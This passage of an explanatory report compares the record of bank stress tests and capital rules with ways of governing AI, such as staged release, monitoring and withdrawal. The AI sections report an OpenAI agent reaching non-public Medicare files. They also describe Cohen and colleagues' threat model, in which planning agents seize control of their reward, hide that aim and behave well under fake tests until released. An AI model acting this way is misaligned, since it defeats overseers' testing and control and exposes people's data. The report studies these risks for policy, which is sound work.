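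Haldane and Madouros therefore suggest giving the two ratios more equal standing. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 must hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets and at least 4 percent of its total assets. With an average risk weight of 80 percent, it needs capital of 6.4. If it manages to lower the average weight to 40 percent, the risk-weighted requirement falls to 3.2, but the bank still needs 4 under the leverage rule. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare overlapping rules like these to a seatbelt and an airbag, which drivers use together because neither protects them perfectly. But each extra rule brings back some of the complexity that Haldane and Madouros wanted to remove.

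### Releasing an AI system in stages

AI developers have no close equivalent to bank capital, but they can prepare by limiting how many people a failure could reach, monitoring for problems and keeping the ability to withdraw the system. The legal scholar Noam Kolt has called for "algorithmic preparedness" against AI harms that are very large and hard to foresee. He wants regulators to combine strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and to give more weight to the worst outcomes. He argues that harms on this scale come from the interaction of complex systems rather than from a single technology.

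In a staged release, a developer gives a system more users or more permissions in steps, each depending on how the last one went. After 3,000 clean test runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so a million uses a day could bring 1,000 failures on the first day. If the developer allowed only 3,000 uses a day, there would be about 3 failures a day at most. After ten days without a failure, the system would have 30,000 clean uses, and the upper limit on its failure rate would drop to 1 in 10,000. The developer could then allow 30,000 uses a day, again with at most about 3 failures a day. After another ten clean days, it could allow 300,000.

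This calculation assumes that someone notices every failure and that three failures a day would be tolerable. It also assumes that each use carries the same risk among 300,000 others as among 3,000. Releasing in stages can't guarantee that, as the Millennium Bridge showed. But the people on the bridge felt it move and could walk off. Releasing in stages still helps against a hidden threshold if the harm is obvious and the developer can return to the previous stage.

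### Watching for harm and withdrawing a system

Medicine has long combined trials with surveillance. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that AI developers should do the same, because some harms arise from complex interactions during use and are nearly impossible to anticipate. They describe how reports to an American database helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in some people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Officials issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Such reports can also improve later tests. When a database of faulty medical devices revealed failures that differed by race, health officials issued guidance on whom to include in trials.

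An automated monitor of AI conversations usually has to be told what to look for, and people may not agree on what that should be. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal courts to predict who would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. Using the same data, the developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same thing for every group. Monitoring therefore works best alongside an open channel through which users and outsiders can report whatever worries them, as doctors can report a symptom nobody told them to look for.

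Once a developer knows about a problem, it has to act quickly, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there is usually no time to retrain a deployed model in full. The developer can block some requests, take away a tool, go back to an older version or switch the system off. Each of these gets harder as people come to depend on the system, as OpenAI found when users objected to its withdrawal of GPT-4o. If many hospitals or banks have built their work around the same model, switching it off disrupts all of them at once. A developer that wants the option of withdrawing a system has to make sure beforehand that its customers can manage without it.

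### A proposal for early warning and buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply bank buffers to AI. It focuses on models that developers use inside their own companies. Few rules cover these models, which are often more capable than the ones developers sell.

The early-warning part is a reporting system. Developers' staff, outside testers and researchers would tell a government clearinghouse about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws such as backdoors. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a group of specialists who had already agreed on their first steps, such as cutting off a model's network access. It would also compare reports from different companies. If the same trick for getting past safeguards worked at two developers in the same period, it could warn the others, which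 neither company could have done from its own records.

The other part sets restrictions that tighten as the danger grows. Mehta measures how much damage a model could do by multiplying three numbers:

exposure = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning how many people and systems it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

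In Mehta's worked example, an imaginary company uses a model as a research assistant. *C* is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the best estimates of *A* and *R* are 0.70 and 0.15, which gives an exposure of about 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so Mehta uses the top of the plausible range for *A* and *R*, 0.85 and 0.25. The exposure doubles to about 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> threshold for his strictest tier, so incomplete disclosure leads to tighter restrictions.

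A model in that tier needs at least 1,000 hours of testing, but Mehta discounts hours worked by testers who lack independence or full access. The company's own testers worked 1,200 hours, which count as 360, and the outside testers' work brings the total to 588. The model also scores 0.62 on how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. As a result, the company may not give it more users or tools, and must stop it writing to software that feeds the company's products until an independent audit is done.

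Nobody has tried any of this, and Mehta ran no experiments. He describes his thresholds as illustrative and proposes a voluntary pilot. The American agencies he has in mind cannot demand such reports, although the European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. He expects companies to manipulate the scores, as banks have done with risk weights, and suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit this.

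One weakness of the formula is that a model's score falls when a competitor builds something more autonomous, because *A* compares each model with the most autonomous one in the industry. If a rival doubled the top level of autonomy, the upper value of *A* in the example would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43 and the exposure to 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The model would leave the strictest tier although it was as dangerous as before. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage and wants restrictions to tighten across the industry when capabilities rise quickly. That would require the clearinghouse to lower the thresholds at least as fast as the scores fell.

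His buffers also differ from a bank's capital, which covers a loss after it has happened. A cap on users or a longer period of testing only makes the loss less likely or smaller. Two of his three measures are based on advance tests, so the scheme would miss some of the same risks as those tests.

### Systems that may be impossible to test safely

Early warning is useful only if there is time to respond. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that some future systems may not leave that time, and that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger beforehand. Kolt is the scholar who called for preparedness, and his co-authors here include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

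One concern is long-term planning agents. Such an agent makes plans and prefers those it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learning system, which receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. People control the reward and may withhold it. A sufficiently capable agent could get more reward by taking control of the source and preventing anyone from interfering. It would therefore have an incentive to escape human control, and to hide that aim until it could succeed.

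To find out whether an agent would take such an opportunity, a tester has to offer it one. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, points out that if the opportunity is real, the test itself may cause the disaster. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may realise this and behave well until its release. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy in an interview that fake opportunities might fool weaker agents for years and then fail on the first agent able to see through them. Hundreds of published successes would then be no evidence about that agent. An online essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, adds that nobody could try again after a complete loss of control.

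Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them. Keeping a finished model from the public would not be enough, because the danger would begin as soon as the agent ran inside the company. Cohen says governments should relax the rules once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

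This conclusion has something in common with the case for simple bank rules. Haldane and Madouros also favour some outright prohibitions, because these don't depend on anyone's model being correct. Their example is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, a 37-page law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking and lasted for more than six decades.

But a ban also depends on an assessment in advance, because someone has to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". Cohen proposes using indirect measures of capability such as computing power, which is easier to measure than an agent's intentions. He accepts that the ban would also cover some harmless systems.

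It is also unclear how many real systems the argument covers. Cohen said in the interview that the chatbots of the time got most of their ability from imitating human text and were only weak reinforcement learners. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which makes his argument more relevant, but a system trained with rewards may not plan to maximise them over the long run. Cohen has also designed an agent that would have no motive to escape. It works in a sealed room and seeks reward only until the door opens, so it gains nothing from changing the world outside. He admits it would be inconvenient for some applications.

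### Noticing harm in time and stopping it

People who favor preparation and people who favor a ban both expect tests to miss things. They disagree about whether anyone would notice the harm and stop it in time. Delay matters most when harm spreads. A fault that causes ten cases a day will have caused 560 if the developer takes eight weeks to notice it. If the fault instead starts with ten cases and the number doubles every week, there will be 2,560 by then.

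A case at OpenAI supports preparing for failures that tests miss. The company reported in a July 2026 post that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods, following incidents involving the model, and had later restored it with monitoring. Testing before internal use had not prevented the incidents, but the company noticed them, could stop the model at once and had not yet released it to the public. This is the company's own account, and it can't show that the new monitoring would catch a different kind of failure. It also doesn't address Cohen and colleagues' worry about agents capable enough to hide what they are doing.

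A second case from 2026 went less well. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was told in September. The company could have switched the agent off at any time, but for weeks it didn't know that it had a reason to. The government, which was better placed to check what had happened to its files, found out even later. The case shows that a developer may not quickly notice what its own system has done, even when the system isn't trying to hide it. It isn't an example of the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe, because nothing suggests that the agent was beyond human control.

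Harm is hard to stop once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do with it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Vadlamani and colleagues note that openness also lets users evaluate a model themselves, so outsiders may find problems sooner than in a closed system. The developer can partly stage the release by first offering the model on its own servers and publishing the weights only if that goes well. But it will learn only about the original model, because it can't observe the versions that other people will make. If it discovers a dangerous flaw after publication, it can warn people and release a safer version, but every copy of the old file will still work.

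## How well have bank stress tests predicted trouble?

How much supervisors should prepare for problems that stress tests miss depends on how often the tests miss them. Bank stress tests have a long enough record to check, but checking it is difficult. A supervisor predicts what a bank would lose if, for example, unemployment reached 10 percent. In most years unemployment stays well below that, so the prediction can't be checked against the bank's actual losses.

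Researchers have therefore had to find inventive ways to run backtests, which compare a prediction with what then happened. The best backtests also help to show whether a test failed because supervisors chose the wrong scenario, misjudged the losses it would cause or left out how others would react.

### Simple tests on the eve of 43 crises

Before the crisis of 2007 and 2008, central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested many banking systems and found very little wrong. In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) looked at 30 countries that had experienced a banking crisis since 1974. More than a third had published test results under an IMF programme between 2005 and mid-2007, and nearly all of those results were reassuring.

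Alfaro and Drehmann asked whether anyone could have done better with the data available at the time. For each of 43 crises, they used only data from before the crisis to fit a simple model that predicts a country's growth from its own recent growth. Their stress scenario was a shock, applied a year before the crisis, equal to the largest amount by which growth had ever fallen short of the model's prediction. They then compared the resulting fall in growth with the real one.

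Suppose a country usually grows by 3 percent a year and the model's largest error was 2.5 points. The test would simulate growth of about 0.5 percent. If growth then falls to −2 percent in the crisis, the real fall of 5 points is twice the simulated one.

The real fall was larger in 29 of the 43 crises, including all 11 that began in 2007 or 2008. The test was too mild in 24 of the 29 crises where growth had averaged at least 2 percent over the previous three years, but in only 5 of the 14 where growth had been lower. So a test based on a country's own history did worst in good times, when a warning would have been most useful.

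Some of these apparent failures to choose a bad enough scenario may be failures to include how banks and firms react. On average, growth dropped to −2 percent about three quarters after a crisis had begun. Banks in trouble lend less, and firms that can't borrow cut jobs, so the banking crisis probably caused part of that drop. To match it, a supervisor would have had to include in her scenario the damage that the banks were about to do. Alfaro and Drehmann acknowledge that their model doesn't capture this feedback. It also leaves out the government rescues that made some outcomes milder.

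Only just over half of the crises followed a weak or unusually volatile economy. That is a problem for the standard test, which assumes that a recession comes first and bank losses follow. In 28 of the 43 crises, the statistical relationship in the one-variable model also broke down around the time of the crisis. A real stress test may use hundreds of equations, and its results are reliable only if they all still hold when depositors and lenders suddenly change their behavior.

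### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Alfaro and Drehmann studied stress tests they had designed themselves. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt a test that a regulator had relied on for years.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies set up by Congress, buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law had created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and obliged it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to build the test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad house prices and sharply higher or lower interest rates, plus another 30 percent of that amount.

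Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded in 2002 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency if they met the capital standard set by the government's stress test. Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

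Frame and colleagues concentrated on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They first fed the actual path of house prices and interest rates into OFHEO's model, so any remaining error had to come from how it estimated defaults. At the end of 2007, the model put the two-year default rate at about 0.5 percent, but the actual rate was about 2 percent.

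OFHEO had fitted the model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the older data, borrowers with down payments of less than 10 percent were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down 40 percent or more. By the end of 2008, newer data put the ratio at 16. When Frame and colleagues refitted the model every quarter, using only data available at the time, its errors during the housing crash fell by about half. Adding local unemployment and county house prices improved the model further. OFHEO may have failed to update it partly because the law required the agency to publish the whole model, which meant every change had to go through cumbersome rule-making.

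The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11 percent from their peak, but they fell by almost 18 percent. The table shows when each combination of model and scenario would first have projected losses above the companies' minimum capital for this risk, which was 0.45 percent of the mortgages they guaranteed.

| Loss model | OFHEO's house price scenario | The actual fall in house prices |
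|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with added data | Late 2007 | Second half of 2006 |

Correcting either fault alone would have brought the warning forward by about nine months, and correcting both would have given almost two years' warning. The neglected model is the more serious fault, because OFHEO could have updated it at any time, whereas nobody in 2006 knew how far house prices would fall. Frame and colleagues don't think a mild scenario is enough to make a test bad, since requiring enough capital to survive anything might cost more than it is worth. But they criticise OFHEO for assuming that prices would rise slightly for the first ten quarters, because new mortgages are most likely to default in their early years.

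Even the improved test gives the implausible result that the two companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. This is because OFHEO tested only the mortgages already on the books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 would not have included those loans.

A test of the two companies alone, with an up-to-date model, would have shown well before they failed that they were short of capital, so interaction was not the main fault here. It did play some part, because foreclosures push down house prices, and two companies of this size couldn't have cut back without affecting the housing market. Frame and colleagues warn that forcing the companies to raise capital quickly in 2006 might have tightened mortgage lending and made the crisis worse.

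### European banks that passed and then needed rescue

In July 2010, European supervisors published test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November, Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks, and in December the state took control of Allied Irish.

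The results of the next test came out on 15 July 2011. The test covered 90 banks with about 65 percent of the European banking system (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017, *Backtesting European Stress Tests*). Twenty banks fell below the pass mark of 5 percent, by a combined €26.8 billion. Once supervisors counted the capital that banks had raised by the end of April, only eight were still short.

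Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the bad scenario, more than twice the pass mark. In October 2011 the French and Belgian governments agreed to break it up, and Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion. Bankia's Spanish parent group passed narrowly. The state took control of it in May 2012, and later that month the bank asked for another €19 billion.

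These banks failed for different reasons. Allied Irish and Bankia had lent heavily to property developers, and supervisors had underestimated the losses on those loans. After a more thorough review in March 2011, the Irish central bank told four banks to raise another €24 billion in capital. Bankia restated its 2011 profit as a loss of nearly €3 billion. A stress test that starts from wrong figures for existing loans will give wrong results whatever scenario it uses.

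Dexia's trouble came more from how it borrowed. It had used short-term loans to pay for long-term bonds, and in 2011 its lenders grew nervous and stopped renewing the loans. Supervisors had tested whether banks would have enough capital but hadn't tested whether anyone would still lend to them. The scenario was also too mild for Dexia and other holders of government bonds, because neither European test included a government default, though Greece went on to restructure its debt in March 2012.

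### Checking loss estimates against the real economy

Philippon and colleagues found a way to backtest a scenario that never happened. They focused on the 2014 European test, in which 123 banks each projected their loan losses over three years and for separate countries, under an expected scenario and a bad one. Together, a bank's projections showed how sensitive it expected its losses to be to the economy.

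The researchers estimated that sensitivity with the equation

log(*ℓ*/(1 − *ℓ*)) = *α* + *βθy*

where *ℓ* is the share of loans lost, *y* combines growth, inflation and the change in unemployment, *θ* is how strongly losses in a country respond to its economy, and *β* is how strongly the particular bank responds. *α* is a constant for each bank. They then replaced the imagined *y* with the real one for 2014 and 2015, and compared the losses that the equation predicted with the provisions for bad loans that banks reported.

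Suppose a bank projects losses of 0.6 percent if the economy grows by 2 percent, and of 1 percent if it shrinks by 1 percent. Actual growth is 0.5 percent, halfway between the two scenarios. The equation then predicts a loss of about 0.77 percent, slightly below the midpoint of 0.8 percent because the equation works in proportions. If banks typically lose much more than the equation predicts, they have understated how sensitive their losses are to the economy.

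On average, the predictions were neither too high nor too low, for large and small banks alike. They explained 43 percent of the variation in how far losses departed from the expected scenario in 2014, and 21 percent in 2015. Share prices supported the result. When economic news raised a bank's predicted losses by 1 percent of its capital, its shares fell by about 0.3 percent that day, after adjusting for the market as a whole.

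This is good evidence about the loss model, but it can't show whether supervisors had anticipated the right crisis, because the researchers used the economic conditions that actually occurred. Philippon and colleagues found that countries with weak banks hadn't received easier scenarios, which rules out one kind of favouritism, but all the scenarios could still have left out the danger that mattered.

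Actual growth in 2014 and 2015 was also slightly above the expected scenario and far above the bad one. The backtest therefore shows that banks correctly judged small departures from the forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about a severe recession, when statistical relationships often break down, as Alfaro and Drehmann found. Philippon and colleagues also had to leave out 32 banks with some of the worst histories, because banks restructuring after state support followed different rules.

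Within the sample, banks from countries with weaker banking systems, notably Italy, lost more than predicted. The researchers also backtested the 2011 exercise and found it much less informative. Most of its predictive power came from the expected scenario, which was too optimistic, and the projected sensitivities explained little beyond that. They credit the improvement by 2014 partly to closer checking by the European Central Bank and partly to public funds that made it safer to report bad news, much as Judge argued about the American test of 2009. The 2011 data didn't divide each bank's losses by country, which may have made the older test look worse than it was.

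### Sound losses and a misleading capital ratio

A supervisor can estimate a bank's losses correctly and still pass a bank that has too little capital. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Acharya, Engle and Pierret, 2013) compared American and European test results with a method that uses share prices and other public market data to forecast how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the market. The tests' projected losses compared well with the market-based ones, but supervisors then required far too little capital because they based the requirement on risk-weighted assets.

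Suppose two banks each have assets of 100 and must have capital of at least 5 percent of risk-weighted assets after the test. The first holds mostly government bonds, with an average risk weight of 30 percent, and has capital of 3.5. It loses 1.5 in the test, leaving 2 against risk-weighted assets of 30, so it passes with 6.7 percent. The second holds business loans, with an average risk weight of 80 percent, and has capital of 6. It loses 2.5, leaving 3.5 against risk-weighted assets of 80, so it fails with 4.4 percent. A further loss of 2 percent on all assets would wipe out the first bank, even though it passed, while the second would still have capital of 1.5.

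Dexia had large holdings of government and municipal bonds. In the 2014 version of their study, Acharya and colleagues report that the banks with the best risk-weighted ratios did no better than the rest when the European debt crisis worsened in 2011. The ranking of banks by required capital also matched the market's ranking more closely when the requirement depended on total assets. This agrees with Haldane and Madouros's findings on leverage ratios at large banks.

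Market prices are an imperfect standard for judging stress tests, because investors can be as complacent as supervisors. Before mid-2007, protection against a banking collapse was unusually cheap, so a test that agreed with the market would also have underestimated the risk.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had never been through the Federal Reserve's stress test when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets had exceeded $100 billion only since 2021, and its first test under the rules was due in 2024.

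An earlier test probably wouldn't have caught the problem. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value during 2022 as the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4 percent. But the Federal Reserve's severe stress test scenarios for 2022 and 2023 described a deep recession in which long-term rates fell, which would have made the bank's bonds more valuable.

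By the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank meant to keep until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them, and its equity was about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave this loss out of its capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds, but it could avoid selling only if depositors kept their money there. More than 90 percent of the deposits were above the insured limit, and many belonged to technology companies that had the same investors and heard the same rumours.

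On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. By the following morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers had asked for another $100 billion. Together, the withdrawals and requests came to more than four fifths of its deposits.

In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed its supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. One kind of test had given a warning, since the bank had failed its own internal tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, as Kitco (2023) reported from the review. During 2022 the bank didn't try out its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, and it lacked the arrangements to use it. Supervisors discussed examining its interest rate risk that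 year but postponed the examination until the third quarter of 2023.

The bank collapsed as fast as it did because depositors reacted to one another. But they were also reacting to a real loss, which anyone could have found by valuing the bank's bonds at market prices. If supervisors had done this when testing the bank alone against a 4-percentage-point rise in interest rates, they would have seen that most of its capital was gone. They still could not have known that it could fail within two days without some view of how depositors might behave.

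### Which faults did the damage

*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) describes a failure at the Swiss bank UBS. The bank held mortgage-backed securities that had lost very little in the past, so it concluded that partial insurance would fully protect it. Its internal models counted the insured securities as having no risk. Even if UBS had tested itself against the exact crisis that followed, it would have found nothing wrong. In the crisis, it lost so much that it needed state support.

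The other case is Iceland. On 19 August 2008, the IMF wrote that stress tests "suggest that the system is resilient". The country's three largest banks collapsed in October, when they could no longer renew their foreign borrowing.

Sorting these cases by cause takes some judgement, since most of them involved more than one fault.

| Case | Main fault | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Loss model out of date | Mild scenario, no new loans |
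| UBS, 2008 | Loss model ignored insured holdings | No housing crash in the data |
| Icelandic banks, 2008 | Reactions of foreign lenders | Poor loans |
| Allied Irish Banks, 2010 | Losses on property loans underestimated | Withdrawals by depositors and lenders |
| Dexia, 2011 | Reactions of short-term lenders | No government default in the scenario, low risk weights |
| Bankia, 2012 | Losses on property loans underestimated | Deep recession in Spain |
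| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Scenarios with falling rates, and reactions of depositors | Bonds counted at their purchase price |

In four of the seven cases (Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, UBS, Allied Irish, and Bankia), testers mainly missed losses in the firms' existing business rather than the effects of interaction. A better component test could have found those losses, which supports improving ordinary tests before building elaborate models of the whole system.

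However, the count is weaker evidence against the interaction view than it may appear. It takes each bank's losses as given, but some of those losses came from other institutions' actions. UBS lost money on mortgage securities partly because many holders were trying to sell them at once. An investigator who looks at one bank at a time will tend to find that bank's own mistakes. Seven well-known failures are also too few to show how common each fault is.

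### When a test removes its own evidence

Every case in the table is a failure that tests did not prevent. A test that works is much harder to recognise. Suppose supervisors project that the bank with capital of 5 and a pass mark of 3 would lose 2.5 in a recession. That would leave it 0.5 short, so it raises another 0.5. If the recession comes and the bank loses 2.5 as predicted, it survives with capital of 3. It also survives if there is no recession. Both cases are recorded as a warning followed by survival, so counting failures is not enough to distinguish a good warning from a false alarm.

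Ten American banks had to raise more capital after the 2009 test, and nobody can know how many would have failed otherwise. Alfaro and Drehmann point to a similar puzzle for supervisors who rely on a bank's own models to identify its risks. If those models are good, the bank should already have used them to reduce the risks they reveal.

Supervisors' questions can have the same effect as a failed test. A post on the World Bank's finance blog reports that European banks that faced closer scrutiny during a stress test later reduced their average risk weights, a measure of credit risk, by 5.6 percentage points more than banks that faced less. Banks can lower their risk weights without becoming safer, so the true effect on risk may be smaller.

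Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing predicted losses with actual losses, as Philippon and colleagues did, instead of counting bank failures. Raising capital doesn't change the losses on a bank's existing loans, so researchers can still check the prediction. This stops working if the bank responds to the test by selling its riskiest loans, because the buyer then records the losses.

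It is much easier to judge whether a warning was right when nobody acts on it. Silicon Valley Bank failed its own tests for withdrawals, did too little in response, and then couldn't pay its depositors. But one case can't show how often these tests are right, and supervisors can't responsibly ignore warnings to gather more evidence.

### Weak as early warning, useful in a crisis

Borio and colleagues know of no test of a whole banking system before the 2007 crisis that identified the growing danger. They argue that the tests missed it because a financial system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. In a boom, borrowers repay their loans, house prices rise, banks report high profits and investors charge little for taking risks. A tester who starts from these figures has to assume an enormous shock to produce any damage, and colleagues will probably dismiss such a shock as unrealistic.

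One measure of banks' fear of lending to each other is the gap between the interest rate they charge each other for three-month loans and the expected overnight rate. Before August 2007, the gap had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points. During the crisis, it rose above 3 points. In 2006, anyone who proposed a stress test scenario with a 3-point gap would have had trouble getting it taken seriously.

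Borio and colleagues tried a common way of testing new products, treating mortgage-backed securities like company bonds with the same credit rating. They assumed default rates as high as the worst ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression. For bonds that didn't default, they assumed a price fall three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. From early 2007, the securities' actual prices fell further than this in every rating class except the highest. The scenario was extremely severe, but the method wrongly assumed that the new securities would behave like company bonds.

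Testing becomes easier once a crisis has begun. Supervisors can see which loans are going bad, banks' figures already show some of the damage, and managers are more willing to listen. Alfaro and Drehmann's results are consistent with this, because their simple tests were usually severe enough where growth was already weak. Borio and colleagues agree with Judge that a crisis test needs the backing of public money. They also want supervisors to demand a fixed amount of new capital instead of a higher capital ratio, so that banks can't comply by cutting their lending.

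Borio and colleagues consider the feedback loops that most tests leave out central to financial instability, but they doubt that testers can add them by asking firms how they would react and then repeating the question. Firms have reasons to misreport, their own models may be wrong, and nobody has a reliable way to turn the answers into an outcome. These objections apply directly to the method the Bank of England later used. The Bank's exercise did find specific mismatches between firms' plans, which falls short of predicting an outcome but is more than Borio and colleagues expected from such surveys.

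For early warning, they would look at whether lending and property prices have risen far above their long-run trends. These indicators can't show which bank will fail or when, but supervisors could use them to decide when to make their scenarios harsher. That would at least work against the tendency for tests to be, in effect, mildest when the danger is greatest.

Their verdict dates from 2012, and European tests had improved by 2014. In July 2025 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness*, a review of the research by Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues that gives their own views and not the committee's. Pedro Duarte Neves of the Bank of Portugal, in a policy brief for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), lists the main benefits that a Basel working paper from the same year found in two decades of tests of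 individual banks. Banks took less risk, especially under close scrutiny. Published results helped investors to discipline banks, and tests in a crisis helped to restore trust. Banks could have gained from these effects on people's behaviour even if the tests had predicted nothing.

Duarte Neves thinks that making the usual scenario harsher would add little, because the European tests of 2023 and 2025 were already the most severe so far. A single scenario also misses dangers specific to one bank. He favours reverse tests. In the one the European Central Bank announced in December 2025, each bank has to identify geopolitical events that would lower its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. If supervisors had set Silicon Valley Bank such a task in 2022, without limiting it to geopolitics, a rise in interest rates alone would not have been a full answer. Losses on most of its bonds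 didn't count against its capital until it sold them, so the bank would also have had to identify what might force it to sell.

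## Does the test change what is tested?

A bank that knows how its supervisor will measure it can change its business to suit the measure. Suppose supervisors have found that business loans lose 2 percent in a recession. This is an average of safe loans, which lose 1 percent, and risky ones, which lose 3. The example bank has 100 in loans, half of each kind, and capital of 5. Supervisors correctly project that it would lose 2 and end with 3, the minimum it needs to pass.

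Then supervisors start using the result to set how much capital the bank must hold. Risky loans pay more interest, and supervisors count them the same as safe ones, so the bank gradually replaces its safe loans with risky ones. Supervisors still project a loss of 2. When the recession comes, the bank loses 3 and ends with capital of 2. The old data were accurate, but they came from a time when banks had less reason to prefer risky loans.

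Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once authorities use them for control. Banks have exploited both crude and detailed capital rules, so finer categories alone don't solve the problem. The harm depends on how much banks adjust and how soon supervisors notice.

### When banks supply the measure

The clearest evidence comes from rules that let banks calculate their own risk. Under the second Basel Accord, German banks could use their own statistical models if their supervisor approved them. The capital a bank needed for a loan then depended on its estimate of how likely the borrower was to default. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig checked those estimates against German loan records.

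In the 2016 version of the study, default rates were between half a percentage point and one percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. Loans made under the banks' own models also defaulted more often than loans made under the older rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them.

The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The underreporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it. Part of it may still have been unintentional, because the financial crisis began soon after the rules took effect, and a model fitted to good years will underestimate defaults in bad ones.

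Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found something similar in banks' trading, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). Large banks report a "value at risk", a daily loss they expect to exceed on only 1 day in 100. If the figure is accurate, a bank's losses should exceed it on two or three days out of 250 trading days. The regulator multiplies the figure by 3 to set the capital requirement, and raises the multiplier to as much as 4 if losses exceed the figure too often.

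Suppose a bank's true figure is 130 million but it reports 100 million. It then must hold 300 million in capital instead of 390 million. If the regulator later imposes the full penalty, the bank must hold 400 million, only 10 million more than if it had reported the true figure.

The researchers found that after a bank's own capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figure more often in the next quarter. Turbulent markets could cause this even if banks did not underreport on purpose, because they reduce capital and also produce unexpected losses. To separate these explanations, the researchers used a point in the penalty schedule where the gain from underreporting changes abruptly, and the results again pointed to deliberate underreporting. Underreporting was especially frequent when risk in the whole financial system was high, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

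In both studies, the banks calculated the measure themselves. But the Federal Reserve runs its stress test with its own models, so a bank can't just enter a lower number. To improve its result, it has to change what it holds, at least on the day of the test.

### Projected losses that barely changed

By 2014, the Federal Reserve's stress test results had become easy to predict. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, compared 18 banks' projected losses on each kind of loan in the 2013 and 2014 tests. The correlation between the two years was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

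Much of this is due to the banks' size. JPMorgan Chase lends far more than KeyCorp every year, so its projected losses will be larger in any test. Loss rates, which divide the loss by the amount lent, are a fairer comparison. Their correlation was 0.74 across all kinds of loan, or 0.90 without one extreme value. For individual kinds of loan, it ranged from 0.41 for second mortgages to 0.99 for consumer loans other than mortgages and credit cards, and was higher in every case than a year earlier.

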